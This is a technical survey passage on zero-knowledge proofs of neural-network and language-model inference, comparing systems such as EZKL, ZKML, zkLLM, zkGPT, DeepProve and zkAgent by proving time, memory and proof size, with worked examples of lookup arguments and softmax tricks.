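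Memory use grows in proportion to the size of the grid. A 256-bit field element takes up 32 bytes, so a column with 2²⁵ rows needs 1 GiB, or 4 GiB in its longer form. The example's 37 columns need 148 GiB in that form, not counting selectors, tables and temporary copies. Chen and colleagues used a grid of 13 columns and 2²⁵ rows to prove a distilled GPT-2, whose 81.3 million weights take up only about 163 MB at 16 bits each. It was the largest model they could prove on a server with 1 TB of memory.

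Time and memory thus grow at similar rates, but memory has a hard limit. A model owner can probably wait two hours for a proof instead of one, but a proof that needs 2 TB of memory cannot fit on a 1 TB server. The power-of-two rule makes this worse, since one row too many doubles the grid. Tying the weights in the grid to a commitment that the owner published earlier takes further work. The tests in *Artemis* (2024), a system for Halo2 proofs that include such a commitment, used a 1 TB server for VGG16, while Chen and colleagues had used 256 GB. A small image generator with 19.5 million parameters ran on a server with 2 TB.

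### The Modulus Labs benchmark

In January 2023, researchers at Modulus Labs, a company working on proofs of AI for blockchains, published *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of general-purpose and specialized provers. They ran the same multilayer perceptrons through six proof systems and recorded proving time and memory as the networks became larger and deeper. A multilayer perceptron is a stack of weight matrices with a non-linear function after each. Groth16, Gemini and Halo2 rely on elliptic curves, Winterfell and Plonky2 use hashes and smaller fields, and zkCNN uses sumchecks.

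Perceptrons are convenient for this because their size is easy to control. Doubling the depth doubles the number of weights, and doubling the width quadruples it. But they have no attention or softmax, so a prover that does well on them could still be slow on a language model.

The paper puts the extra computation at around a thousandfold, but its own timings imply much less. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 commentary by noze, points out that a small perceptron took about 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove with zkCNN's approach, a factor of 75. That is close to the factor of roughly 70 for zkCNN on VGG16. After comparing the six systems with what real applications would need, Cao and colleagues chose none of them for production and argued for a custom prover.

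### EZKL: from a model file to a proof

EZKL is an open-source program that made Halo2 proofs available to people who know machine learning but no cryptography. It starts from an ONNX file, which lists a network's operations and weights in a standard format.

1. The owner exports the network to ONNX and decides which of the inputs, outputs and weights stay private.
2. EZKL multiplies every decimal number by 2^scale and rounds it. At scale 7, for example, 0.3 becomes 38.
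3. In a calibration step, EZKL runs sample inputs through the network to choose the scale, the range of the lookup tables and the number of rows.
4. It compiles the circuit and creates one key for the prover and one for the verifier.
5. For each real input, the prover runs the network, fills the grid and makes the proof. The verifier can check it on the command line, in a browser or in a blockchain contract.

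For a table of a given size, a higher scale requires a narrower range. A table for inputs from −32 to 32 has about 8,000 entries at scale 7 and 262,000 at scale 12, because each extra bit of precision doubles it. A narrower range saves rows, but if a real input produces a value outside it, the prover cannot finish, and the failure leaks a little about the hidden values. Softmax was hard to calibrate even in a small test, so *opp/ai* (2024) removed the softmax layer from a digit classifier when comparing EZKL with another compiler, keras2circom.

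*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed proving a secret model's benchmark results, which is close to what the auditor in the negotiation would want. But each test question needs its own run of the model inside a proof.

EZKL's language-model benchmarks already used large machines. *Benchmarks*, by EZKL contributor Inference Labs, covers nanoGPT, a small training version of GPT-2, on a machine with 28 cores and 448 GB of memory. A chart in *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), a paper on proving transformers one layer at a time, shows EZKL's proof exceeding 14 MB at width 512 (the number of values representing each token), after which compilation runs out of memory on a 64 GB machine.

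Wang's other figures for EZKL conflict with this. His description of the experiments gives 19.3 seconds and 26 KB for the feed-forward part of a layer at width 64, and says anything wider needs more than 64 GB of memory. An appendix, which used a different processor and 128 GB, lists proving times of 89 seconds at width 64, 412 at 128 and 1,847 at 256, and a failure at 512. If EZKL cannot compile anything wider than 64, it cannot produce a 14 MB proof at width 512 on the same machine, so the 14 MB figure deserves little weight. The limit is better supported, because in all three accounts EZKL fails before width 768, which the smallest GPT-2 needs. In the appendix, proving time grows about 4.5-fold each time the width doubles, slightly faster than the number of weights.

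A large proof would at least be consistent with the design. A Halo2 proof contains commitments and opened values for each column, so it grows when a compiler adds columns to limit the number of rows.

### The ZKML compiler

Chen and colleagues automated the choice of layout. Their compiler, ZKML, takes a network in TensorFlow's format and considers several ways to build each operation. For every combination, it simulates grids with different numbers of columns and counts the rows exactly. It then estimates the proving time from the number of transforms and MSMs, using timings of these operations measured once on the user's machine, and picks the layout with the lowest estimate. For GPT-2, the search took 185 seconds, while generating a real proof for every layout would have taken an estimated twelve and a half days.

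The choice greatly affects proving time. Fixing the number of columns raised it from 637 to 1,474 seconds for VGG16. Allowing only one way to build each operation raised it from 34 to 860 seconds for a small recommendation model.

The table gives results with KZG commitments. Operations are the additions and multiplications of one ordinary run, and memory is that of the server.

| Network | Parameters | Operations | Memory | Proving time | Proof size |
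|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 8,100 | 0.4 million | 256 GB | 2.45 s | 6.6 KB |
| ResNet-18 | 0.28 million | 82 million | 256 GB | 53 s | 15.7 KB |
| VGG16 | 15.2 million | 628 million | 256 GB | 637 s | 12.1 KB |
| Twitter's recommendation model | 48.1 million | 96 million | 256 GB | 359 s | 6.8 KB |
| Small image generator | 19.5 million | 22.9 billion | 1 TB | 3,601 s | 28.7 KB |
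| Distilled GPT-2 | 81.3 million | 189 million | 1 TB | 3,652 s | 28.1 KB |

Chen and colleagues describe ZKML as faster than earlier systems at a given accuracy. They base this on ResNet-18, which classified small photographs slightly better than zkCNN's VGG16 and took 53 seconds to prove instead of 88. The comparison is fair if any classifier will do. On VGG16 itself, with hardware as close as possible to zkCNN's, ZKML took 584 seconds, over six times as long as zkCNN. However, its proof was much shorter, at 12 KB instead of 341 KB, and faster to verify. The optimizer reduced the overhead of using a general-purpose system but did not eliminate it. Quantization barely reduced the accuracy of the three image classifiers they tested.

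The image generator needs about 120 times as many operations as GPT-2 but took no longer to prove. A likely reason is Freivalds' method from 1977, which ZKML can use for matrix products. To prove that B = W·A, the prover computes B outside the circuit, and the circuit only checks that B·r = W·(A·r) for a random vector r. For n × n matrices this takes about n² steps instead of n³. The method greatly reduces the work for an image generator, which applies the same weights at many positions, so A has many columns. It doesn't help when a language model processes a single token, because A then has only one column.

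The GPT-2 result appears to cover a single token. A network with 81.3 million parameters needs roughly 163 million operations per token, close to the 189 million in the table. The grid size is also about right for one token. Half of the operations are multiplications, which fill 15.7 million rows at six per row. That is just under 2²⁴, so the grid needs 2²⁵ rows once everything else is included. Proving therefore took about 45 million picoseconds per parameter per token on a CPU server, compared with about 0.56 picoseconds for FlashProve on a GPU in 2026.

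The reported time to verify the GPT-2 proof is 18.70 seconds. This is probably a misprint for milliseconds, because no other network's proof in the KZG results took more than 93 milliseconds to verify.

### Ninety hours for one word

Li and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that proving a single-word result from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters takes 90 hours. They call their source a recent study, but it is a post on Modulus Labs' company blog, *Chapter 14: The world's 1st on-chain LLM*. The figure is therefore one company's account of its own demonstration, which is weaker evidence than a benchmark others can repeat. The model's size matches GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

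If one word means one token, 90 hours come to 216 million picoseconds per parameter and token, nearly five times as long as Chen's GPT-2 proof took. Hardware and memory may each explain some of the difference. The larger model has 18 times as many parameters as the one that filled Chen's 1 TB server, so a single grid for it could have needed well over 10 TB. Modulus Labs almost certainly had to prove it in pieces and then show that the pieces fit together. At 90 hours per word, proving a bargaining agent's 100-word offer would have taken about a year.

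## The first proofs of 13-billion-parameter models, 2024

Modulus Labs needed 90 hours to prove one word from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed about 13 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens. They abandoned the general-purpose grid and returned to sumcheck, which adds little work to a matrix product, and they wrote their prover to run on a GPU.

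The non-linear functions were harder to prove. Halo2's lookup argument sorts a column and then computes a running product cell by cell. Each step depends on the one before it, which suits a GPU badly. Sun and colleagues instead used tlookup, a lookup argument that needs no sorting. Their method for attention, zkAttn, uses tlookup to prove softmax with small tables.

### tlookup

Suppose the prover has a secret list of values S_i and wants to show that all of them appear in a public table with entries T_j. It counts how often each table entry occurs in the list and calls these counts m_j. If every value is in the table, then

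> Σ_i 1/(X + S_i) = Σ_j m_j/(X + T_j)

for every X. If some value is missing from the table, no choice of counts makes the two sides equal for every X, so a random X almost certainly exposes the difference.

With the list (3, 1, 3, 1), the table (0, 1, 2, 3) and arithmetic modulo 101, the protocol runs as follows.

1. The prover commits to the list and to the counts m = (0, 2, 0, 2).
2. The verifier picks a random value for X, say 10.
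3. The prover computes the fractions and commits to them. Modulo 101, 1/13 is 70, because 13 · 70 = 910 leaves a remainder of 1, and 1/11 is 46.
4. A sumcheck establishes that each fraction is correct and that the two sums agree. The left side is 70 + 46 + 70 + 46 = 232, or 30 modulo 101, and the right side is 2 · 46 + 2 · 70, which is also 30.

If the prover changes the last value of the list to 7, the left side becomes 91. The counts for the other three values, (0, 1, 0, 2), give only 85. The false counts (1, 0, 0, 0) would give 91, since 1/10 is 91 modulo 101, but the prover would need to know the 10 to find them, and it has to commit to the counts before learning the 10. The field in zkLLM has about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so the prover has practically no chance of guessing correctly.

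Each fraction depends on a single value, so a GPU can compute many of them in parallel, and the total work grows in proportion to the length of the list. To look up a function, the prover uses a random factor to combine each input and its output into one number, as in Halo2.

tlookup also handles rounding. Sun and colleagues multiply all weights and intermediate values by 2¹⁶ and round them to integers. The product of two such numbers carries a factor of 2³², so the prover has to divide it by 2¹⁶ before going on. It writes the product as 2¹⁶ · Z′ + R, looks up the remainder R in one table, and looks up Z′ together with the function's output in another. Two tables of 65,536 entries are enough, while a single table for rounding and function together would need 4.3 billion.

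### zkAttn

The ZKML compiler proved the division in softmax directly. zkAttn avoids it by subtracting the same number c from every score z_i in a row, which does not change the resulting shares. If c is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, each new exponential already equals its share:

> e^(z_i − c) = e^(z_i) / e^c = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials add up to 11.107, and the logarithm of that is about 2.41. The shifted scores are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and their exponentials are 0.664, 0.244 and 0.090.

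The prover only has to prove that the finished row adds up to 1, not that it computed the logarithm correctly. This is enough because a larger c makes every exponential smaller, so only one value of c gives the right sum. With c = 2.3, the row would add up to 1.11. Rounding c to 2.41 makes the sum in the example 0.998, so the check has to allow a small tolerance.

The exponentials themselves still need a table. In zkLLM, a score has passed through two multiplications by the time it reaches softmax and carries a factor of 2⁶⁴. A table for all possible shifted scores would need 2⁸⁰ entries. zkAttn splits each score into digits instead. For e^(−2.41), this takes three steps:

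1. The prover writes 2.41 as 2 + 0.4 + 0.01 and proves that the digits add up to the right number.
2. It looks up e^(−2) = 0.1353, e^(−0.4) = 0.6703 and e^(−0.01) = 0.9900 in three tables with ten entries each.
3. It proves that the output is the product of the three, 0.0898.

Thirty table entries thus replace 1,000. zkLLM uses five digits, each with 65,536 possible values. The three lowest add up to less than 2⁻¹⁶, so the prover treats their exponentials as 1 and only proves that they are valid digits. (In the example, ignoring the last digit would give 0.0907.) The other two digits represent the whole part of the score and the fraction.

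The tables hold integers. With each table at a scale of 1,000, e^(−2) is stored as 135 and e^(−0.4) as 670, and their product, 90,450, represents 0.09045 at a scale of a million. The prover does not have to round after this multiplication, but it would if it multiplied 16 factors, one for each of 16 bits. Rounding the table entries still causes an error, which Sun and colleagues show is at most proportional to k · (n/θ)^(1/(k+1)), where k is the number of digits in use, n is the number of scores in a row and θ is the output scale. With two digits, reducing this bound tenfold requires an output scale a thousand times larger.

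The same method covers activation functions that contain a sigmoid in the tested models, because the sigmoid of z is the first output of a softmax over z and 0. For normalization, which rescales each token's numbers by their typical size, the prover uses one lookup to shorten the input and another to find the inverse square root.

### Measurements on one A100

Sun and colleagues tested eight open models from Meta's OPT and LLaMA-2 families on one A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory. Each proof covered 2,048 tokens of web text. The last column of the table gives proving time divided by the number of tokens and by the model's nominal size.

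| Model | Committing once | Proving | Proof size | Verifying | GPU memory | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 11.8 s | 73.9 s | 141 kB | 0.34 s | 1.9 GB | 289 |
| OPT-350M | 33.1 s | 111 s | 144 kB | 0.59 s | 2.4 GB | 155 |
| OPT-1.3B | 127 s | 221 s | 147 kB | 0.90 s | 3.7 GB | 83 |
| OPT-2.7B | 273 s | 352 s | 152 kB | 1.41 s | 6.6 GB | 64 |
| OPT-6.7B | 654 s | 548 s | 157 kB | 2.08 s | 15.0 GB | 40 |
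| OPT-13B | 1,270 s | 713 s | 160 kB | 3.71 s | 22.9 GB | 27 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 531 s | 620 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s | 15.5 GB | 43 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 986 s | 803 s | 188 kB | 3.95 s | 23.1 GB | 30 |

For LLaMA-2-13B, a proof covering 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds, which is 0.39 seconds per token, or 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token. A short text would take longer per token. Xia and colleagues found that the public code does not support prompts much below 1,024 tokens, the shorter of the two lengths they measured.

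OPT-13B has 104 times as many parameters as OPT-125M. Committing to its weights takes 108 times as long, but proving takes less than ten times as long. Proving time depends heavily on the number of intermediate values, and attention produces many of them whatever the size of the weight tables. Each attention head has a table of 2,048 × 2,048 scores, and the total number of heads rises about elevenfold, from 144 to 1,600. In separate tests of a single layer's attention, text length also affected proving time much more than model size did. In Xia and colleagues' tests of LLaMA-2-7B, doubling the text from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens similarly raised the share of time spent generating the witness from about 32% to 44%, while the share spent opening commitments fell from 36% to 26%.

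Proving time per parameter and token therefore falls by a factor of ten as models in the same family get larger, with the same prover and GPU. This measure is only fair for comparing models of similar size.

Memory was no longer the main obstacle. ZKML had needed a server with 1 TB of memory for a model with 81 million parameters, while the prover for LLaMA-2-13B peaked at 23.1 GB. The model takes up 26 GB at 16 bits per weight, so the GPU cannot have held all of it at once. The public code works through the layers one at a time.

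Sun and colleagues estimate that zkLLM is about 50 times faster than the Halo2 system that Kang's group published in 2022. They ran both on the same hardware, but extrapolated the Halo2 times for models above 1.5 billion parameters because that prover ran out of memory. The later ZKML results give nearly the same ratio, with ZKML taking 3,652 seconds for distilled GPT-2 and zkLLM taking 74 seconds for the somewhat larger OPT-125M. However, the GPT-2 proof appears to cover only one token, while the OPT proof covers 2,048. If so, zkLLM is more than 150,000 times faster per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a GPU and ZKML ran on a CPU.

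At least two groups have re-run the public zkLLM code on LLaMA-2-7B. Xia and colleagues give a proving time of 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens in their breakdown of costs. That is a thirteenth of the original 620 seconds on a similar card, so the figure may not cover the whole proof. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, used the code as a benchmark for their own protocol, which checks only random samples of the computation. In their run, the zkLLM proof took 388 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. zkLLM does not use the tensor cores that give the A100 most of its advantage in AI work, which makes a faster result on a cheaper card less surprising. Anchuri and colleagues do not give the number of tokens. Their time would come to 27 picoseconds per parameter and token with 2,048 tokens, or 54 with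 1,024, so the original 43 is plausible either way. They copied the proof size and verification time from the original paper, so their re-run does not confirm those.

### Overhead compared with a plain forward pass

Sun and colleagues report no running times without a proof, so the overhead can only be estimated. A forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. For LLaMA-2-13B and 2,048 tokens, that is 2 × 13 billion × 2,048, or about 5 × 10¹³ operations. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits, so the pass takes at least 0.17 seconds. If the card runs at half its peak speed, the proof takes about 2,400 times as long as the pass, and at a third of the peak, about 1,600 times. The true factor depends on how well the serving program uses the card, so the estimate supports only a rough figure of a thousand or more.

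*VeriLoRA* (2025), a related prover, has a similar overhead. It proves steps of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further, and it uses the same softmax shift as zkLLM. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

Both comparisons are with processing a whole text at once. Decoding 2,048 tokens for a single user would take an A100 at least 34 seconds, because it would have to read 26 GB of weights for each token. The overhead relative to decoding would be at most 24.

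### What the proof covers

A zkLLM proof covers one forward pass over a given text. The model's architecture is public and its weights are secret. Sun and colleagues had in mind a regulator who sends a prompt to an AI company and wants to know whether the answer came from the company's model.

The 2024 proofs do not include a rule for choosing the next token from the model's scores. The owner of a bargaining agent could therefore prove which scores her model gave to the possible next tokens, but not that she sent the token an agreed rule would have picked. If the rule is to pick the token with the highest score, the other side could check the choice from the scores. With random sampling, the other side would also need to know that the owner did not choose the random numbers.

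The proofs use approximations of the non-linear functions. Sun and colleagues report a total error of around 1% in the output, similar to the rounding error of 16-bit floating-point numbers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 6.520 to 6.528 for LLaMA-2-13B. Such small losses are possible because a field of about 255 bits can hold numbers with many digits.

Solberg objects that zkLLM approximates these functions without specifying the exact integer function the server must run. The check on the softmax rows shows that this gap is real. If a row may miss its target sum by about 1%, roughly 1,300 distinguishable shifts pass the check for the same row, and a pass of 2,048 tokens through LLaMA-2-13B has about 3.3 million rows. A dishonest prover can therefore change the scores slightly in many places, perhaps enough to swap two words that the model rates almost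 equally. Sun and colleagues bound the error but do not report testing whether a prover could exploit the tolerance this way.

Another objection is that buyers may infer too much from a valid proof. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a proof ties an output to the committed weights and not to the amount of computation, so a provider could commit to a nominally large model that does only a small model's work. Gong, Liu and Li do not regard this as a flaw in soundness. In the negotiation, the auditor would be responsible for noticing such a model before vouching for the commitment.

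### The public code

The readme for the public implementation of *zkLLM* warns that nobody has audited the code for security and that it is not ready for industrial use. The protocol is interactive, and the program runs the prover's and verifier's steps side by side. A deployed version would have to separate them. Ideally, it would also use the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the prover derives each random challenge by hashing the earlier messages, so it needs no verifier while making the proof. The readme describes these changes as a redesign of the entire system. *VeriLoRA* includes the Fiat–Shamir step.

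The need for interaction is a bigger drawback between opponents than between a company and its regulator. The security analysis assumes a verifier who may try to learn the weights but honestly reports whether the proof passed. An opponent in a negotiation might gain from saying that it failed, and the model's owner could not use an interactive proof to show a third party that it had passed.

Sun has since stopped working on the project. He writes in *Message for the Web3/Blockchain Community Regarding zkLLM* that he cannot guarantee it would pass a security audit. On his project page, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, he gives as one reason for stopping the remaining overhead compared with 16-bit floating point, which he expected would take "revolutionary advancements in cryptography" to overcome. He was too pessimistic, since by autumn 2026 provers with smaller fields and hash-based commitments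 had brought the overhead below a factor of 100.

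## Proving whole replies of language models, 2025 to mid-2026

A zkLLM proof covers one pass through the model, but a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. An operator could prove a reply with a separate proof for each token. The first proof would cover the prompt, the second would cover the prompt and one token of the reply, and so on, so the operator would prove the early part of the text hundreds of times.

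A prover can cover a transformer's whole reply with a single pass over the finished text, because the computation at each position depends only on that token and those before it. Adding a token at the end changes nothing that the model computed for earlier positions. Suppose a bargaining agent writes "we accept your offer". While generating this, the model processes "we" and scores every possible next token, then processes "we accept" and scores them all again. One pass over the finished sentence gives the same scores, with those for the second word at the position of "we" and those for the third at the position of "accept". The proof must also cover the choice of every token. If the rule is to take the highest score, the prover shows that no other token scored higher.

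For a reply of 512 tokens to a one-token prompt, proving each token separately would cover 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 131,328 positions. A single pass covers 512, about 257 times fewer. The number of attention scores in each head falls from 22.5 million to 131,328, a factor of 171. A longer prompt widens the gap because every separate proof includes it. With a prompt of 512 tokens, separate proofs would cover 392,960 positions and a single pass 1,023, a factor of 384.

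A prover could also store values from earlier tokens, as servers do during generation, but it would have to prove that every value it reads back is the one it stored. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) judged both approaches too computationally demanding and proved the finished sequence instead.

### Fewer roundings

Proving a single pass also became faster. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a pass through GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a server with a 16-core Xeon processor. The proof was 101 KB and took 0.35 seconds to check. The paper's matrix dimensions suggest a text of 32 tokens, which would mean a proving time of 0.68 seconds per token.

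More than half of this time goes into lookups, mostly to prove that the prover rounded correctly. zkGPT keeps numbers to 16 bits, so it has to rescale and round after most multiplications and divisions. The prover supplies the rounded result and proves that it lies in the right range. To show that 17/5 rounds to 3, it proves that

> 5 · (2·3 − 1) ≤ 2 · 17 < 5 · (2·3 + 1)

which is 25 ≤ 34 < 35. For a false result of 4, the left side would be 35 and the check would fail.

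Constraint fusion combines consecutive calculations so that the prover rounds only at the end. Normalization, for example, needs the standard deviation of a list of numbers. Earlier systems rounded the mean, then the variance, then the square root. For the list 2, 2, 2, 3, 6, the mean is 3, the variance of 2.4 rounds to 2, and the square root of 2 rounds to 1. The true standard deviation is 1.55, so the answer should be 2. With fusion, a single check covers all three steps. For n numbers x_i with the sum S and the result q, it is

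> n³ · (2q − 1)² ≤ 4 · Σ_i (n·x_i − S)² < n³ · (2q + 1)²

(The formula printed in the paper has n instead of n³ and lacks the factor 4.) In the example, q = 2 passes the check because 1,125 ≤ 1,200 < 3,125. The check fails for q = 1 because 1,200 exceeds the upper limit, which would be 1,125. Qu and colleagues show that fusing two roundings never increases the error.

Fusion cannot remove the rounding before an exponential, because the lookup table's inputs must be whole numbers. Merging the exponential with the search for the largest score in a row of 32 would require a table with 2⁵¹² entries. Fusion does remove about half of the roundings in normalization and in GPT-2's activation function, and nearly 30% of those in attention. By the paper's formula, the share removed in attention would rise to about 62% for 512 tokens, because the number of scores grows faster than the number of other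 values. Without fusion, the proof takes 33.2 seconds.

Another optimization, circuit squeeze, makes better use of the processor's 32 threads. GKR works through a network one layer at a time, and each layer of GPT-2 is so small that the threads spend much of their time waiting for each other. zkGPT's prover commits to the rounded values anyway, so the checks for different layers are independent and can run in parallel. Without circuit squeeze, the proof takes 36.5 seconds.

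Qu and colleagues also ran zkLLM on GPT-2, which took 15.8 seconds on an A100. They argue that zkGPT is far more efficient because the GPU has 30 times the computing power of their CPU. That figure counts the GPU's tensor cores, which zkLLM does not use, so the comparison overstates zkGPT's advantage. zkGPT's time of 21.8 seconds may also exclude some of the work needed for secrecy, because the paper describes zero knowledge as a property that masking polynomials can add to the protocol.

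### One proof for the whole reply

DeepProve proves complete sequences from GPT-2 at about 174 tokens per minute and from Gemma 3, a Google model with 270 million parameters, at about 86. At these rates, proving a 512-token reply would take about three minutes with GPT-2 and six with Gemma 3. Xia and colleagues note that these are peak rates on the faster of two CPU machines. On the slower one, each token takes about a third longer. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

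Lagrange, the company that develops DeepProve, describes in its *engineering updates* how the tests grew from 10 tokens to GPT-2's full 1,024 on the same hardware. The public code may have covered less than the paper. In *Jolt Atlas* (February 2026), a paper on a competing prover, Benno, Centelles and colleagues wrote that DeepProve's open-source version had no lookup argument for reading entries from a table. A language model starts with such a step, when it replaces each token with the list of numbers that represents it. Without a proof of this step, a prover could run the network on a different text.

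*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) includes this step and the choice of each token in its proof. For a 512-token text from GPT-2, the May 2026 version reports a proving time of 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds in total, and 0.42 seconds to check the proof. According to Xia and colleagues, a later version reduces proving to about 0.30 seconds per token, or 154 seconds in total.

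zkAgent's reported speedup over zkGPT is 767-fold, which implies about 44 hours for 512 separate zkGPT proofs. That is plausible. At 21.8 seconds each, 512 proofs of 32-token texts would take three hours, and the average text here is eight times as long, which makes it about 25 hours if proving time grows in proportion. Avoiding the repetition accounts for a factor of about 257, and the remaining factor of three must come from other differences between the provers. The verifier also benefits, because it would have needed 4,361 seconds to check all the separate proofs.

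Proving the whole text in one pass requires a quantization method in which later tokens don't affect how earlier ones are rounded. If the prover chose the scale of its integers from the largest value in the whole text, a late token could change the rounding of all the earlier ones, and the pass would no longer match what the model computed while writing. Wang and colleagues derive their scales from the weights alone, so the scales are the same for every input. They also guarantee that an honest prover can always finish.

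Agents often use tools as well as write text. A bargaining agent might look up a market price and base its offer on it, and a proof of the model's computation would not show that the agent's operator had invented the price. zkAgent adds a proof for each tool call. For data from a website, it can use zkTLS, which proves that the data arrived over an authenticated connection to that site. For a program the provider runs, it can use a zkVM, which proves that the program ran correctly. In a test with a coding assistant, the complete proof took 99.74 seconds to make and 0.28 seconds to check.

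### GPT-2 on a laptop

Memory requirements fell too. Jolt Atlas proves GPT-2 in about 38 seconds on a MacBook with 16 GB of memory, whereas the ZKML compiler needed a 1 TB server for a smaller version of the model. Jolt Atlas's prover splits large lookup tables into small ones, much as zkAttn does for exponentials. For suitable functions, eight tables of 256 entries can replace one table of 2⁶⁴ entries covering all 64-bit inputs. On nanoGPT, which has 250,000 parameters, Jolt Atlas took 14 seconds, compared with 237 seconds in EZKL's published benchmark.

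These times are hard to compare with those of other systems, partly because Benno and colleagues do not give the length of the GPT-2 text. The stages they list for GPT-2 add up to 38 seconds but do not include BlindFold, the step that makes the proof zero-knowledge.

Jolt Atlas also changes the model. To shrink its tables, it divides the inputs of some activation functions by four and leaves the weights as they are. The hyperbolic tangent of 1 is 0.76, for example, but that of 1/4 is 0.24. Benno and colleagues report output differences of up to 55 on a scale of 128, or 0.43 if 128 stands for 1. They consider this acceptable for most uses, but it is a large error for a function whose values lie between −1 and 1.

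### Proving layers in parallel

A model has to compute its layers in order, but once it has run, all the intermediate values exist, so different machines can prove different layers in any order. The proofs of consecutive layers must use the same values for the data passed from one layer to the next.

NanoZK does this with a commitment at every boundary. Each layer's proof shows that the layer's output matches the commitment that the next layer's proof starts from, and a chain of hashes fixes the order. The prover needs only enough memory for one layer at a time, but it has to commit to the values at every boundary, and the total proof grows with the number of layers. Each layer's proof takes about 6.9 KB, so GPT-2's 12 layers need 83 KB. The number of proofs also reveals the number of layers.

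Wang measured complete NanoZK layers, with attention and the feed-forward part, only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, where one layer took 94 seconds on a CPU. Attention alone took 184 seconds at width 256. For the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, he projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, including about 25 for attention. Getting from 184 seconds to 25 requires assuming that the circuit grows fourfold and that the GPU is 30 times as fast as the CPU, the top of Wang's own range of 15 to 30. If the circuit grew ninefold, in line with the square of the width, and the GPU were 15 times as fast, attention would take 111 seconds and a layer about 154.

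Wang also measured a smaller speedup from parallel proving than he projected. On a single CPU, 14 workers (one for each of the 12 layers and two for the input and output) finished only 2.66 times as fast as one worker, because they competed for the processor's cache. He expects proving GPT-2 to take about two minutes on 12 GPUs but did not test this.

DeepProve provides better evidence that splitting works. Lagrange describes dividing one run of a model into parts and sending them to separate machines. Gailly and colleagues report up to 1,855 tokens per minute this way, with less memory per machine. If this figure is for GPT-2, it is 10.7 times the rate of a single machine, and a 512-token reply would take about 17 seconds to prove. The extra work caused by splitting depends on how many machines shared the job, so the rate alone does not show it.

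*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the model more finely, into operations such as a softmax or a normalization. Each operation has its own proof method, which developers can reuse in models with a different architecture. The paper reports smaller proofs, verification that takes less computation, and better numerical accuracy than earlier work. It describes its efficiency only as "competitive" with the best interactive protocols, which require the prover and verifier to exchange much more data.

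### Merging many proofs into one

Splitting leaves the verifier with many proofs. The prover can merge them with recursion, which treats the verifier's check as a computation and proves that it was done correctly. Each merge replaces two proofs with a single proof that both pass, so eight proofs become four, then two, then one. The final proof is no larger than if there had been only two to begin with. Merges on the same level can run in parallel. But every merge requires another proof, and expressing a verifier's check as a circuit takes considerable work.

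A different Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, applied recursion to DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The method cuts each matrix into small segments, proves them separately and merges the proofs row by row and layer by layer. According to the paper, the framework can support the whole model with a proof of constant size. The benchmarks cover selected components on a workstation with one RTX 5090 graphics card and 64 GB of memory.

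Proving the step that replaces tokens with their number lists took 4,823 seconds. Proving the step that encodes each token's position in the attention queries took 19,275 seconds, or more than five hours, and this step occurs in every layer. Proving it for ten layers, one after another, would take the workstation over two days. Converting the model to integers also increased its size from 680 GB to 2.5 TB. The work gives a design for proving DeepSeek-V3, but its benchmarks do not show that proving a reply is practical.

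Accumulation is a cheaper way to merge. Instead of proving that each check passes, the prover combines the claims and leaves one check for the end. Take the claims 2 · 3 = 6 and 4 · 5 = 20. The prover first sends the cross term 2 · 5 + 4 · 3 = 22. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and both claims become

> (2 + 10·4) · (3 + 10·5) = 6 + 10·22 + 100·20

Both sides equal 2,226. If the prover claimed that 4 · 5 = 21, the right side would be 2,326. Sending 12 as the cross term would hide the error, but the prover would have to know the 10 in advance.

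An earlier scheme, Mira, adds proofs to a running total one at a time, so 1,024 proofs take 1,023 consecutive steps. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) makes it possible to combine two totals, so the same number of combinations takes ten parallel rounds. This shortened proving from 8,663 to 1,398 seconds for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and from 5,976 to 2,646 seconds for LLaMA-2-7B.

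Chen and colleagues measured these times on complete models, but with very short texts of two tokens for GPT-J and one for LLaMA-2-7B. They used a server with 64 threads and 4 TB of memory. The LLaMA proof was 22.85 MB and took 100 seconds to check. ZKTorch cannot accumulate some types of operations, so its proofs do not have a constant size.

The paper also gives reason to doubt the per-token figure for ZKML, an older compiler from the same research group. On the same hardware, ZKTorch proved GPT-2 in 599 seconds and ZKML in 3,601. Chen and colleagues also give ZKML's time as 159 seconds per token, which would mean its proof covered about 23 tokens. The operation count still suggests a single token, but if 23 is correct, ZKML took about 2 million picoseconds per parameter and token instead of 45 million.

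### The 150-second claim and the measured costs

In March 2025, the company Polyhedra made the most striking claim for a larger model. Its *New Compiler, zkPyTorch, Accelerates Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Machine Learning* reports a proving time of about 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, on a single CPU core. The figure also appears in a preprint that, as noze points out, describes no experimental setup.

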